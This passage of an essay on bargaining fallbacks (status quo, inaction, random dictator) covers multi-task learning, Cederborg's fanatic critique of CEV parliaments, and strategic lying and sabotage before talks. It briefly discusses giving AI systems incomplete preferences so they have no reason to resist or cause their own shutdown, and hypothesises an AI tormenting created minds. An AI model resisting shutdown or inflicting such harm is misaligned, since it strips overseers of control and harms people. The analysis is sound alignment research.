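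Petersen defends incomplete preferences without defending the status quo. He compares the agent to a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, so it picks one arbitrarily and walks towards it. For a divided agent, picking arbitrarily is closer to a lottery over who decides than to Wentworth's committee, which would stay where it was.

In the comments, Wentworth objected that once the agent has picked a plan, it acts as though its preferences were complete, so Petersen has only made the agent complete them at the start. Petersen replied that the agent might choose differently if it faced the same options again, which an agent with a strict preference wouldn't do. Discovering options it hadn't thought of can close some gaps in the agent's preferences, but Petersen proves a limit on how many.

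The dispute matters to the philosopher Elliott Thornley's proposal to give AI systems incomplete preferences so that they have no reason to give anything up to prevent or cause their own shutdown. Wentworth worries that trades between subagents could bring back such a reason, but he says he never worked through the mathematics connecting these trades to what a single agent would commit to.

### Inertia as an assumption

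Incomplete preferences leave some pairs of options unranked, but they don't by themselves tell an agent to keep the status quo. In 1986, the economist Truman Bewley added an inertia assumption that does, in a theory of choice for people who can't assign exact probabilities. As Ortoleva (2008) explains in *Status Quo Bias, Multiple Priors and Uncertainty Aversion*, the assumption is that a person keeps the status quo unless something else is better according to their incomplete preferences. In Bewley's model, that means better under every probability the person considers reasonable.

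Suppose you think the chance of rain tomorrow is somewhere between 40% and 60%, and someone offers you a bet that pays $12 if it rains and costs you $10 if it doesn't. At 60%, the bet is worth $3.20 on average. At 40%, it is worth −$1.20, so you decline. You would decline the opposite bet, which pays $12 if it stays dry, for the same reason. But taking both bets would earn you $2 whatever the weather. Someone who considers the bets together can secure this gain, while someone who applies inertia to each separately misses it, just as the committee does when it considers one trade at a time.

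This person can also be seen as a small committee. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) models a group that decides by unanimity, and whose members may hold different beliefs, as a single decision maker with Bewley's kind of preferences. The two ends of your range for rain could be the estimates of two forecasters who each have a veto.

Bewley assumes incomplete preferences and adds inertia. Ortoleva works in the opposite direction, assuming that people favour the status quo and deriving the requirement that an alternative be better under every probability in a set. He also describes an experiment by Roca and colleagues (2006), who gave people one option and asked whether they wanted to exchange it for another. People tended to keep what they had even when its odds were unknown and the odds of the alternative were known. Preference for the status quo can therefore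 outweigh people's strong and well-documented aversion to unknown odds.

### Three axioms for staying put

Masatlioglu and Ok (2005), in *Rational choice with status quo bias*, extend the standard theory of rational choice to people whose current situation affects what they choose. Masatlioglu and Ok (2013), in *A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments*, give a simpler set of axioms. When the number of options is finite, three are enough:

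- With the status quo held fixed, removing options that a person wouldn't choose doesn't change the choice.
- A person leaves the status quo for another option only if they would strictly prefer that option with no status quo. If they would choose an option from some set while holding another, they would choose it alone from that set while holding it.
- A very bad status quo doesn't affect the choice between the alternatives. Someone choosing between job offers in Boston and San Diego should make the same choice whether or not the default is homelessness.

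Together these imply that the person acts as if scoring every option on several criteria. With no status quo, they choose the option with the highest total score. With a status quo, they first discard every option that scores lower than it on any criterion, then choose the one with the highest total from the rest. Each criterion therefore works as a veto, like a member of Wentworth's committee. This result needs the second axiom, because under a weaker version someone might be willing to move from x to y and from y to z but not directly from x to z, which no fixed set of criteria with vetoes would allow.

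The model differs from bargaining in how it uses the status quo. Suppose a person's current job scores (4, 4) on two criteria, and three other jobs are available:

| Job | Scores | Total | Gains over current job | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (12, 3) | 15 | (8, −1) | Not eligible |
| B | (5, 9) | 14 | (1, 5) | 5 |
| C | (7, 6) | 13 | (3, 2) | 6 |

With no current job, Masatlioglu and Ok's chooser would take A. With the current job as the status quo, the second criterion rules out A and the chooser takes B. The Nash solution with equal weights is C. In Masatlioglu and Ok's model, the current state only rules options out, whereas in Nash's it also gives more bargaining power to a party with little to gain. A supporter of the status quo who dislikes this effect on bargaining power could prefer Masatlioglu and Ok's rule. However, their rule adds scores across criteria. They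 can infer the scales for one person from that person's choices when there is no status quo, but adding scores across moral theories or separate people would bring back the need for a common unit.

There is good evidence for some of the behaviour the axioms describe. Masatlioglu and Ok cite a 1989 experiment by Jack Knetsch in which about half the participants picked the first of two goods when free to choose. When other participants were given that good at the start and could exchange it, about 90% kept it. In later experiments, between 75% and 85% of participants satisfied the third axiom. These results don't show that people are right to favour what they have. The best reason for respecting the status quo is that people have planned around it, but this doesn't explain why Knetsch's participants were reluctant to trade, because they had owned the good only briefly and had hardly had time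 to make such plans.

### Training tasks as bargainers

One machine-learning method uses a status-quo fallback in which the current state is a list of numbers that anyone can inspect. Engineers often train one neural network on several tasks at once, and a change to its parameters that helps with one task can hurt another. *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game* (Navon et al., 2022) treats the tasks as parties bargaining over the next small change. If the parties don't agree, the parameters stay as they are.

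For each task i, let gᵢ be the direction in parameter space that improves the task fastest, with a length equal to the rate of improvement. A small step Δ improves the task by about gᵢ · Δ, the product of the lengths of gᵢ and Δ and the cosine of the angle between them. Not moving gives an improvement of 0, so with two tasks the Nash solution is the step of limited length that maximises

(g₁ · Δ) × (g₂ · Δ)

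with both factors positive. More tasks add more factors. Up to its length, the solution is a weighted sum of the directions, Δ = α₁g₁ + α₂g₂ + …, where each weight αᵢ equals 1/(gᵢ · Δ). A task that gains little from the step therefore receives a large weight.

Suppose two tasks have directions at right angles, with lengths 10 and 1. Adding the directions produces a step that improves the first task at 99.5% of its fastest rate and the second at only 10%. The Nash step points halfway between the two directions and improves each task at 71% of its fastest rate. Measuring the first task's errors in different units would change the length of its direction, but not where the Nash step points.

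Navon and colleagues tested the method on ten tasks for a simulated robot arm. It succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 83% for CAGrad, an earlier way of combining the tasks' gradients, and 90% for agents trained separately on each task. The method did less well at predicting eleven chemical properties of small molecules, where its errors were on average 62% higher than those of separate networks. The next best method's errors were about 77% higher.

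The chemistry result shows how much the choice of fallback matters. Each step improved on the current parameters, at least approximately, but most tasks would have done better with a network of their own. If separate training had been the fallback, the shared network would have been worse than the fallback for those tasks. Engineers may still prefer one shared network because it is cheaper to run, but their preference is not part of the bargain between the tasks.

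The fallback also changes during training, because the parameters after each step become the starting point for the next. The final parameters can therefore depend on the initial ones, as with the pizza committee. Training stops when no small step would help every task, even if a series of steps that briefly made one task worse would eventually have helped them all.

Later work has changed both the bargaining rule and the parties. *DiBS-MTL* (Murthy and colleagues, 2025) adapts a bargaining method that uses only the direction of each task's gradient, not its length. Rescaling a task's errors unevenly, for instance by squaring them, can change the Nash step's result but not this method's. *Provable Multi-Party Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Human Feedback* (Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studies Nash's product as one of several ways for a model to combine the conflicting preferences of the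 people it learns from, and proves bounds on how much data this requires.

When the parties are people, the model before the new training is an obvious status quo. Each person can try it and judge whether a proposed version is better for them. Small steps are less reassuring for people than for tasks, because a person may care about how the finished model treats them and not about whether each update improved on the last.

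## Does a lottery over who decides reward hostile parties?

Under a lottery over who decides, a party can gain leverage from a project that would be disastrous for others, as party 2 did in the ten-unit example without any ill will. A hostile party wants others to suffer for its own sake, so its favourite option may be close to the worst thing that could happen to them. (A party that only pretends to be hostile raises a separate problem.)

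### A few fanatics in the parliament

In his article on coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Yudkowsky suggests using Bostrom's parliament to settle disagreements between people, with each delegate representing a person instead of a moral theory. In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg (2023) describes what a few fanatics could do in such a parliament.

Cederborg generously assumes that each delegate represents one person's interests perfectly and that the delegates hold a single vote on which successor AI to build. In the scenario, a tiny number of people are fanatics who consider everyone else a heretic and want the AI to hurt heretics as much as possible. They want this out of moral conviction, not as a bluff, much like people who hold the common belief that heretics deserve eternal torture in hell.

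The delegates must negotiate and vote as if one ballot, drawn at random, will decide. They therefore treat a few ballots for the maximum punishment as a small chance that it will happen. The fanatics would trade that small chance for a large chance of a lesser punishment. The heretics would rather suffer the lesser punishment than run even a small risk of the maximum one, and they have nothing else to offer that the fanatics want. So most of the heretics' delegates agree to vote for the lesser punishment, and it wins.

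The lesser punishment can still be horrific, as long as the AI can think of something far worse. In Cederborg's example, the AI creates 10¹⁵ new minds for each heretic, designs them so that the heretic cares about them as much as possible, and torments them for 10¹⁵ subjective years.

The option with the most votes always wins in Bostrom's parliament, so the fanatics never had a chance of imposing the maximum punishment. If the heretics' delegates had known this, they could have voted for what they wanted and won.

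### Yudkowsky's concession

In his article, Yudkowsky presents the parliament as a protection for minorities. He argues that animal-rights activists shouldn't need to seize control of the AI to protect animals. Most people would gain little from hurting animals, so a small group that strongly opposes it should be able to prevent it. The fanatics rely on the same feature, which lets a small group get its way on the issue it cares about most.

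In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky agreed with Cederborg that a random-dictator fallback gives hostile parties an "outsized and potentially fatal amount of power". He calls these parties spoilants, a term that covers both agents that sincerely want the opposite of what others want and agents whose wishes happen to be terrible for others. He says the danger arises when most people's preferences have "negative skew", meaning that the same resources could do them at most 1 unit of good but 100 units of harm.

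Suppose, he says, that 1% of people would like to create Hell for everyone but themselves, and that Hell is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good, compared to nothing. If Heaven is worth 1 to the other 99%, the lottery is worth

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

to them. This is slightly worse than nothing, so they would give up everything to avoid the draw. Yudkowsky concludes that the 1% "can steal the entire future" and that this is more than enough reason not to use the random dictator as the fallback. He adds that anyone who can't reliably see this problem, possibly including himself, isn't reliably smart enough to build such an AI.

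The same calculation works for other numbers. Let p be the hostile party's weight and H the harm of Hell to the majority, as a multiple of the value of having everything. Suppose the hostile party values owning all the resources and putting everyone else in Hell equally, at 1, and would choose Hell if it won the draw. If the majority wins, it takes everything and the hostile party gets 0. The majority's fallback is then

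(1 − p) − pH

which falls to zero when H = (1 − p)/p. For a hostile party of 1%, that is 99, so Yudkowsky's figure of 100 is just past the point where the majority would accept losing everything.

### What the majority would have to pay

The majority's willingness to give up everything sets only an upper limit on what the hostile party can get. Similarly, someone dying of thirst might pay all they own for a bottle of water, but that doesn't determine its price. Neither Cederborg nor Yudkowsky calculates the Nash solution for this case, though the calculation takes only a few lines.

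Suppose the parties can divide the resources in any proportion, and each values its share in proportion to its size. Let x be the hostile party's share. Its fallback is p, so it gains x − p from an agreement. The majority keeps 1 − x and gains

(1 − x) − [(1 − p) − pH] = p + pH − x

These gains add up to pH whatever x is. By the result of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt for two options, the weighted Nash solution divides this total in proportion to the parties' weights. The hostile party therefore gains p × pH, and its share is

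x = p + p²H

until it reaches 1. The first term is what the party would get for its weight alone, and the second is the reward for being dangerous. For a hostile party of 1%, the results are:

| H | Majority's fallback | Hostile party's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 1% |
| 100 | −0.01 | 2% |
| 1,000 | −9.01 | 11% |
| 5,000 | −49.01 | 51% |
| 9,900 | −98.01 | 100% |

On Yudkowsky's figures, the majority would accept losing everything, but under the Nash solution it loses only 2% of the resources. The hostile party gets everything under the Nash formula only if Hell is at least 9,900 times as bad as Heaven is good, which is about a hundred times the ratio at which the majority would accept losing everything.

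Much of this protection comes from counting the weights twice, which squares p and earlier seemed unfair to small minorities. If the two groups had equal weight in the Nash formula, the hostile 1% would get half the total gain. Its share would be 51% at H = 100 and would reach 100% at H = 198.

The result also depends on the frontier being straight. The majority may be nearly as happy with half of the universe as with all of it, which would make it more willing to give some away. If the majority values a share s at √s instead of s, the hostile party gets about 3% at H = 100 and 62% at H = 5,000.

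One review of Cederborg's post says a smaller example would have made it clearer, and suggests one with cake, spanking and five people, one of whom is a sadist. With p = 0.2, the other four would give up all the cake to avoid the draw if a spanking were four times as bad for them as having all the cake is good. At that ratio, the Nash solution would give the sadist 36% of the cake. It would give the sadist all of it only if a spanking were 20 times as bad.

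If the fallback were inaction, worth 0 to both sides, the hostile 1% would get 1% of the resources no matter how bad Hell is, though it would still have a veto.

### How bad could Hell be?

H determines which gambles between Heaven and Hell the majority should accept when the alternative is nothing. If H is 100, they should refuse any gamble where the chance of Hell is more than 1 in 101, and if H is 9,900, any where it is more than 1 in 9,901. Many people would probably refuse to risk endless torture for everybody even if the chance were much smaller than that, so values of H in the thousands are not far-fetched.

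A human tyrant can hurt only people who exist, and only while they live, but Cederborg's AI can create new victims and keep them alive. As H grows, the share the majority would accept losing and the share the Nash solution gives the hostile party both reach 100%, so the gap between them disappears. Even a single fanatic among eight billion people could then be dangerous. The others would accept losing everything once H reached about 8 billion, and the Nash solution would take everything from them once H reached about 6.4 × 10¹⁹. Cederborg's lesser punishment involves 10³⁰ years of torment for each heretic, counting every mind.

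However, a very powerful AI could also build a better Heaven. H compares the harm people fear with the good they hope for, so it becomes huge only if the harm grows much faster than the good. If people cared equally about both, H would be around 1 and the hostile 1% would get 1.01%. It seems plausible that people care much more about the harm, since someone with a long, happy life and flourishing friends may not want much more but would still be horrified by each additional victim. But horror may level off too, in which case H has a ceiling, which nobody has measured.

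Fanatics who care only about punishment can't be bought off with resources, but the Nash formula still separates what the heretics would accept from what they would get. Suppose 1% are fanatics, and the options have these utilities:

| Option | Heretics | Fanatics |
|---|---|---|
| Heaven | 1 | 0 |
| Lesser punishment | −50 | ½ |
| Maximum punishment | −10,000 | 1 |

The draw is worth about −99 to the heretics, so they would accept the certainty of the lesser punishment instead. On a scale from the maximum punishment to Heaven, the lesser punishment is 99.5% of the way up, which is why Cederborg says that the procedure would treat the heretics as almost indifferent between it and Heaven. Yet the weighted Nash solution is a 96% chance of Heaven and a 4% chance of the lesser punishment. The lesser punishment becomes certain only when the value of the maximum punishment to the heretics falls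 to about −500,000. Bostrom's parliament has no formula for choosing among acceptable deals, so Cederborg's outcome is possible under it but doesn't follow from the rules alone.

Giving each party its own share of the resources wouldn't remove the threat. If the hostile 1% can use 1% of the resources to do 1% of the harm of Hell, the majority's fallback is again worth (1 − p) − pH. Hostile parties get their leverage from being able to hurt others when talks fail, and fallbacks other than a lottery can also allow this.

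### Why people are a harder case than theories

Newberry and Ord argue that a moral theory can't gain influence in their parliament just by treating more decisions as high-stakes. They also expect bargaining to discourage votes for extreme options. The formula for hostile leverage supports the first claim, because it depends on H, which measures how much the majority fears Hell, and not on how strong the hostile party's own preferences are. But a party can gain influence by favouring something that others consider catastrophic, and it then has reason to keep its extreme ballot until someone offers a concession in return for withdrawing it.

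Cederborg points out in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* that few people would believe in both a theory and another that is deeply hostile to it. But a population of billions is bound to include people who want others to suffer.

Theories can still conflict badly without malice. Suppose someone has 1% credence in a theory on which it is best to create as many minds as possible, however miserable, and 99% in one on which extreme misery is far worse than happiness is good. The first theory has the same leverage as a hostile party. In practice, the person is probably deciding about a donation or a career and can't create 10¹⁵ minds, so H stays small. They can also treat a theory's appalling recommendations as evidence against it and lower their credence. An AI that serves everyone, however, can't give a citizen less weight for having appalling wishes and still count all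 citizens equally.

### Ignoring hostile preferences

One remedy is to let hostile people take part but disregard their hostile preferences. In a chapter of *Utilitarianism and beyond*, edited by Sen and Williams (1982), John Harsanyi argues that social utility should exclude preferences based on "sadism, envy, resentment, and malice". He reasons that utilitarian morality rests on goodwill towards others, which can't oblige anyone to help one person hurt another. People with such preferences still belong to the moral community, but the hostile part of their personality is excluded. Harsanyi was discussing how to add up utilities, but the same preferences could be excluded before a bargain.

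Malicious preferences are hard to identify. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* describes economic games in which people pay to make others worse off, and distinguishes this spite from punishing someone for violating a social norm. Cederborg's fanatics would say they are punishing wrongdoers. Harsanyi acknowledges that there was still no satisfactory theory of which interests are legitimate.

Cederborg's modified parliament avoids most questions about motives. The AI ignores any preference about a person unless it counts as concern for that person's well-being or that person would approve of the AI taking it into account. In the model with divisible resources, a fanatic who wins the draw can then take all the resources but can't create Hell. Without that threat, the majority's fallback rises to 1 − p, and the hostile party gets only its proportional share, p. The fanatics still have a say on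 other matters.

The rule's wording leaves gaps. An inquisitor may sincerely believe that torture will save Steve's soul, and someone has to decide whether that counts as concern for Steve's well-being. Cederborg thinks any common-sense reading would remove the threat. That seems right for fanatics who want heretics to suffer, but it is less clear for the inquisitor. The rule also covers only preferences about people the AI already serves. A sadist might want to torment newly created minds without caring whether this upsets Steve. That preference isn't about Steve, but it could still frighten him into large concessions. To prevent this, the rule would also have to protect minds that don't exist yet. Even then, it would miss a party whose favourite project ruins everyone else's lives as a side effect.

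Protecting people in this way sometimes means overriding nearly everybody. In Cederborg's example, Dave likes cracking his knuckles and wants to keep liking it, but everyone else wants the AI to make him stop liking it. An AI that does what the group wants would change Dave, which Cederborg's rule would prevent. Cederborg concludes that an AI with this protection no longer simply does what a group wants, and considers that a reason to stop using the group's wishes as the standard.

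Sen and Williams describe a related conflict between personal rights and Pareto optimality. Mr A doesn't want to read a certain book, but wants even more strongly that Ms B not read it. Suppose Ms B would enjoy making him read it more than reading it herself. Both would prefer that he reads it and she doesn't, but if each decides only about their own reading, she reads it and he doesn't. Cederborg's rule might allow a deal, because Ms B could approve of the AI considering Mr A's preference about her.

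It would be simpler to ignore every preference about other people's lives, the remedy considered for Gregg and Jeff. Harsanyi's *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* later proposed something similar for social utility. Ng's *Utility, informed preference, or happiness* (1999) argues that pure concern for others leads to counting their welfare more than once. A child with fifty devoted relatives would count for more than an orphan. Cederborg's rule keeps this unfairness because it keeps kind preferences, but it also lets altruists bargain on behalf of others.

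### Removing the lottery

The other remedy is to stop delegates from expecting a random draw. A tiny group of fanatics would then have nothing to threaten others with, because they could never win a vote. But Bostrom introduced the imagined lottery to keep a majority bloc from having absolute power.

Cederborg illustrates the danger with a case in which 51% of people agree about everything and think it would be "sort of nice" if the AI hurt the other 49% as much as possible. The AI would do so under any rule that selects an option whenever it beats every alternative in a head-to-head vote. In ordinary politics, the risk of civil war would deter a majority with such a weak preference, but a sufficiently powerful AI could carry out the persecution without risk to the majority.

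A lottery over who decides best protects a group that would be dangerous if it won. Suppose living together peacefully is worth 1 to each group, and the majority would get 1.01 if the AI also hurt the minority. Under majority rule, the majority chooses to have the minority hurt. Under a lottery that the majority has a 51% chance of winning, the result depends on what the minority would do if it won. If the minority would take everything and leave the majority with 0, the lottery is worth only 0.51 × 1.01, or about 0.52, to the majority, so it gladly accepts peace instead. If the minority would choose peace anyway, the lottery is worth about 1.005 to the majority, which then has no reason to give up its chance of persecuting the minority unless the minority offers it something in return.

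The lottery gives even less protection without bargaining. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) notes that a random dictatorship can disproportionately harm a minority to satisfy a majority's weak preferences. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) notes in favour of random dictatorship that it gives a minority influence in proportion to its size, whereas averaging people's preferences can give the minority less. The paper also cites the economist Richard Zeckhauser's doubts about letting one person's preferences settle "momentous social decisions".

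A compromise would be to keep the lottery but add Heitzig and Simmons's safeguard, a minimum level of support for dangerous options. A 5% threshold would stop the hostile 1%, but a hostile group of 6% would pass it, and larger groups need only much milder threats. The majority would accept losing everything to the 6% group at an H of about 16, and the Nash solution would give the group everything at an H of about 261. A higher threshold would stop this group too, but it would also disadvantage more minorities that are harmless.

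## Which fallbacks can be gamed by lying or by acting before the talks?

Under a lottery over who decides, a party that isn't hostile can gain by convincing whoever works out the agreement that it is. Before the talks begin, a party can also change the facts that set the fallback, without lying about its preferences. Every fallback can be gamed in both ways, but which lie or act works depends on the fallback.

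### Two lies about ten units

In the example of two parties sharing ten units of money, party 2 sincerely preferred a third project, at (−20, 12), to having all the money spent on its own cause. Suppose instead that party 2 values the project at 0. Its true favourite is then (0, 10), and party 1's is (10, 0). If both are honest, the lottery is worth (5, 5). That point is on the Pareto frontier, so it is also the agreement.

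If party 2 claims that the project is worth 12 to it, the calculation is the same as when this was true. The lottery is worth (−5, 6) on the reported utilities, and the agreement is (0, 10). The lie doubles what party 2 gets and leaves party 1 with nothing. It works equally well if the fallback is for each party to spend its own half of the money, provided half the money buys a half-sized project. Under inaction the same lie gains nothing, because the fallback stays at (0, 0) and party 1 would still refuse the project. The lie does not change the status quo either.

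Under the inaction and status-quo fallbacks, a party can gain from a different lie, pretending not to need a deal. Suppose party 2 says that each unspent unit is worth 0.4 to it, perhaps because it expects to get the money later. Inaction leaves ten units unspent, so party 2's reported fallback rises from 0 to 4 and the agreement moves from (5, 5) to (3, 7). The status quo leaves three unspent, so party 2's reported fallback rises from 1 to 2.2 and the agreement moves from (7.5, 2.5) to (6.9, 3.1). The lottery doesn't change, because neither party's favourite option leaves any money unspent.

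| What party 2 gets | Honest | Claims to want the project | Claims to value unspent money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictator | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Inaction | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Status quo | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.1 |

Party 1 can lie as well. Suppose there is a fourth project that is worth −20 to party 2, and party 1 pretends to value it at 12. If both parties lie, the lottery is worth (−4, −4) by their reported values, and the agreement returns to (5, 5). Lying is still each party's best choice whatever the other does, since an honest party facing a liar gets nothing. The lies do no harm as long as the parties settle, but if the talks broke down, the agent would carry out one of two projects that neither party wants, and each party would lose 10 on average.

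If both parties overstate how much they value inaction, they can lose the deal. Suppose each claims that every unspent unit is worth 0.6 to it. Leaving all the money unspent then appears to be worth 6 to each party, which is more than an even split would give them. The agent therefore does nothing, and both actually get 0.

A group in a large population could also gain a lot by pretending to be fanatics. Under the earlier formula for sincerely hostile parties, a group making up 1% of the population would raise its share from 1% to 11% by claiming to want a Hell 1,000 times as bad for everyone else as Heaven is good. Any other group of that size could make the same claim.

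### Why an honest ballot stops being honest

Gibbard showed that nobody gains by lying in a random ballot that settles the matter, because each ballot affects the outcome only if it is drawn. When the random ballot is only a fallback, a ballot can affect the bargain without being drawn, because the other parties compare every offer with the lottery it helps to make up. Party 2 gains by naming a false favourite because party 1 makes concessions to avoid it.

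Whether lying can game a fallback depends on whether the favourites people name can influence what the others agree to. In the basic two-ballot method of Heitzig and Simmons, everyone submits a consensus ballot and a favourite ballot secretly and at the same time. Party 1 fills in its consensus ballot before it can see party 2's false favourite, so the lie can't win a concession. If the draw goes ahead, the lie may leave party 2 with something it doesn't want. Heitzig and Simmons prove that under this method each voter does best to name a true favourite, even when a group of voters has planned otherwise.

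One of their variants lacks this protection. In it, voters also rate every option, and a proposed compromise wins if every voter rates it at least as high as their average rating for the lottery, calculated from the favourites voters have named. With honest ballots in the ten-unit example, party 1's average for the lottery is 5, so (0, 10), which party 1 rates at 0, fails the test. If party 2 instead names the dreaded project as its favourite, party 1's average falls to −5 and (0, 10) passes on party 1's ratings.

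Heitzig and Simmons acknowledge this incentive and point out that comparing each voter's favourite with that voter's ratings could expose the lie. That would catch only a careless liar, because Party 2 could also rate the project at 12. However, its ratings would then block any compromise that it rates below 6, including an even split.

Even if the ballot is secret, party 2 can tell party 1 before the vote what it claims to prefer. Party 1 might give way if it believed the claim, but it has little reason to, because party 2 could easily be lying.

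Börgers and Smith (2014), in *Robust mechanism design and dominant strategy voting rules*, study a close relative of the two-ballot method. They start from a theorem that Aanund Hylland proved in 1980 for voters who care about the odds as well as the ranking. If there are three or more options and the rule must respect unanimous views about the best and the worst option, only a lottery over who decides gives every voter a best ballot regardless of what the others do. They then add a compromise stage to this lottery. Each voter ranks the options and lists the acceptable ones, and the winner of the draw must choose an option on everybody's list if there is one.

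Voters still have no reason to misstate their rankings, but which options they should list as acceptable now depends on what they expect the others to do. Suppose Maya and two other voters choose between A, B and a compromise that the other two would accept. Maya values A at 1, the compromise at 0.6 and B at 0. If both others favour B, the draw is worth ⅓ to her and she should accept the compromise. If one of them also favours A, the draw is worth ⅔ and she should refuse.

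Börgers and Smith prove that, whatever the voters believe about one another, this method has an equilibrium in which nobody expects to do worse than under the plain lottery, and in some cases people expect to do better. But Maya could accept the compromise because she thinks she is alone, then find out she had an ally. Börgers and Smith also prove that any other rule will sometimes leave somebody worse off than the plain lottery would, if we judge by how people fare once everyone's preferences are known.

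Lying may matter less in practice than these examples suggest. In *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus*, Heitzig and Simmons (2020) simulated more than 2.5 million group decisions under ten voting methods, including MaxParC and the Nash Lottery, and found that strategic voters gained no clear advantage over lazy ones. But each simulated group had a fixed list of options. In Newberry and Ord's moral parliament, delegates can propose new options while they negotiate, so a dishonest delegate could propose something dreadful just to claim it as a favourite.

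### Damage that an agreement would undo

Under the status-quo fallback, party 2 can gain without lying about its preferences by worsening party 1's position before the talks. Suppose that shortly before the talks, party 2 files a lawsuit that freezes two of party 1's six units. The status quo is now (4, 1), and the parties have 5 units to split instead of 3. The agreement moves from (7.5, 2.5) to (6.5, 3.5), a gain of one unit for party 2.

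A general rule follows for two parties with equal weights whose utilities on the frontier add up to a fixed total S. Each gets its fallback plus half of what remains, so party 2 gets

d₂ + ½ × (S − d₁ − d₂) = ½ × (S + d₂ − d₁)

If sabotage lowers party 1's fallback by v and party 2's own by c, party 2's result changes by ½ × (v − c). Sabotage therefore pays whenever it costs the saboteur less than it costs the victim. If party 2 had to give up its own single unit to freeze party 1's two, it would still come out half a unit ahead. (On a straight frontier with a different slope, we would first have to convert one party's units into the other's at the rate the frontier sets.)

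A party with less weight has less to gain from sabotage. If party 2's weight is p, sabotage changes its result by pv − (1 − p)c, where v is the damage to party 1 and c is the loss to party 2. At a weight of 10%, sabotage benefits party 2 only if c is less than a ninth of v.

The rule assumes that an agreement would undo the damage. When the parties settle, party 2 drops the lawsuit and all ten units are available again. If party 2 had burned down party 1's barn instead, party 1 would be worse off by the same amount with or without a deal, and the Nash solution would divide the ten units as before. If party 2 can't recover its legal fees c by settling, it gains ½v − c, where v is the damage the lawsuit does to party 1, so it benefits only if its fees are less than half that damage.

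*Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the original bargaining model to situations where threats play a role. By the formula above, a party that can choose what happens if the talks fail should raise its own fallback relative to the other's as much as possible, even if its own gets worse. If both parties do this, both can end up worse off. Suppose the fallback is inaction, and each party can take one unit from the shared ten and spend it on a weapon that lowers the other's fallback by 3. If neither does, they get 5 each. If only one does, it gets 6 and the other gets 3. If both do, they get 4 each, and neither would gain by disarming alone.

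In *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict*, Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos compare bargaining rules when parties can prepare for failure like this. In the settings they study, spending on "guns" is irreversible. It may improve a party's fallback, but it uses up resources and leaves less to share. When the parties are alike, both do better under the equal sacrifice solution than under the other rules compared. Under this rule, each party gives up the same amount relative to the most it could have hoped for. The fallback has less influence on the result, so parties have less reason to arm. They add that norms against making threats can also reduce the losses from conflict.

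### A flood that only the agent can stop

The inaction fallback does not depend on the current arrangement, so freezing party 1's money gains party 2 nothing if the agent would spend nothing without an agreement. But party 2 can still gain by setting up a harm to party 1 that only the agent's action would prevent. Suppose party 2 diverts a stream the week before the talks. The water will flood party 1's fields, and party 1 will lose 4 units, unless the agent closes a sluice, which it can do without loss to either party. The fallback is now (−4, 0), and the agreement moves from (5, 5) to (3, 7). The agent closes the sluice as part of the agreement, so the fields stay dry, but party 2 still gains 2 units from having diverted the stream.

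Whether this works depends on which kind of inaction the parties use. If the fallback is that the agent stops now, the flood goes ahead. If it is a world in which nobody ever built the agent, there would have been no talks to prepare for, and party 2 would presumably have left the stream alone. This second version protects party 1 only if somebody can tell why party 2 diverted the stream, and party 2 would probably hide its motive, for example by saying that it was watering its garden.

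A lottery over who decides depends on neither the current arrangement nor what happens without the agent. Party 2 can still prepare for it by making possible something that party 1 dreads, or by letting a real fanatic represent it. A nation that did the latter wouldn't be lying about what its representative wants, so no test of sincerity would detect the tactic. If the lottery's weights depend on the number of people behind each party, a party can also recruit. If the fallback is instead for each party to act with its own share, the obvious preparation is to seize a larger share before the talks.

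### Paying people to stop

*Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) describes deals between people with different moral views. In one example, Paul becomes a vegetarian because Victoria agrees to give 1% of her income to fight poverty, and both think the world is better for it. The fallback is whatever they would have done without the deal. Ord points out that this could reward bad behaviour, because someone who thinks animals don't matter morally might start eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop.

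The rule for sabotage gives the amount a campaigner pays a man to stop eating meat. Suppose the meat costs him $50 a year more than vegetarian meals he likes just as well, and the campaigner would pay up to $400 a year to stop him eating it. If they split the gains equally, the campaigner pays him $175 a year, which is half the difference between $400 and $50.

Ord compares this to insurance, which makes people more careless, and accepts that it could destroy a good part of the value of moral trade in some areas. He doubts that moral trade would do more harm than good overall, because people would stop making offers if they strongly believed the offers made things worse. That reply is less convincing when there are many buyers. Each campaigner may be right that paying one more person does some good, even though the prospect of payment leads more people to eat meat. The reply also doesn't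 help parties who share an agent, since they can't simply withdraw from the procedure that sets their fallback.

A buyer also needs what Ord calls counterfactual trust. Victoria has to believe that Paul wouldn't have given up meat anyway, and Paul may not know. Escrow can make people keep their promises, but contract law can't establish what they would have done without the contract. Ord thinks the problem is smallest for short deals between friends who can trust each other's sincere judgment, conditions that two nations negotiating over an AI system don't meet.

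Climate policy provides good evidence that people inflate a baseline when it pays. Under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), projects in developing countries earned carbon credits for cutting emissions below an estimate of what they would otherwise have been, which served as the fallback. Some projects were at factories making the refrigerant HCFC-22, which produces a waste gas called HFC-23. Weight for weight, HFC-23 warms the climate 11,700 times as much as carbon dioxide does. According to River Resource Hub's *Kyoto's Carbon Offsetting Moves from Tragedy to Farce*, buyers would pay around $140,000 for the destruction of a tonne, 70 times what it cost to burn. Factories could therefore profit by making the gas in order to destroy it.

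*Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) found that plants produced significantly less HFC-23 when they couldn't claim credits for destroying it. Their total refrigerant output also seemed to depend mainly on the CDM's rules. The Environmental Investigation Agency (2010), a campaign group, reports from the plants' own submissions that refrigerant output at several plants matched the amount eligible for credits every year, after being lower or more variable before crediting began. Two plants had lower waste rates when they couldn't earn credits and raised them once they could again.

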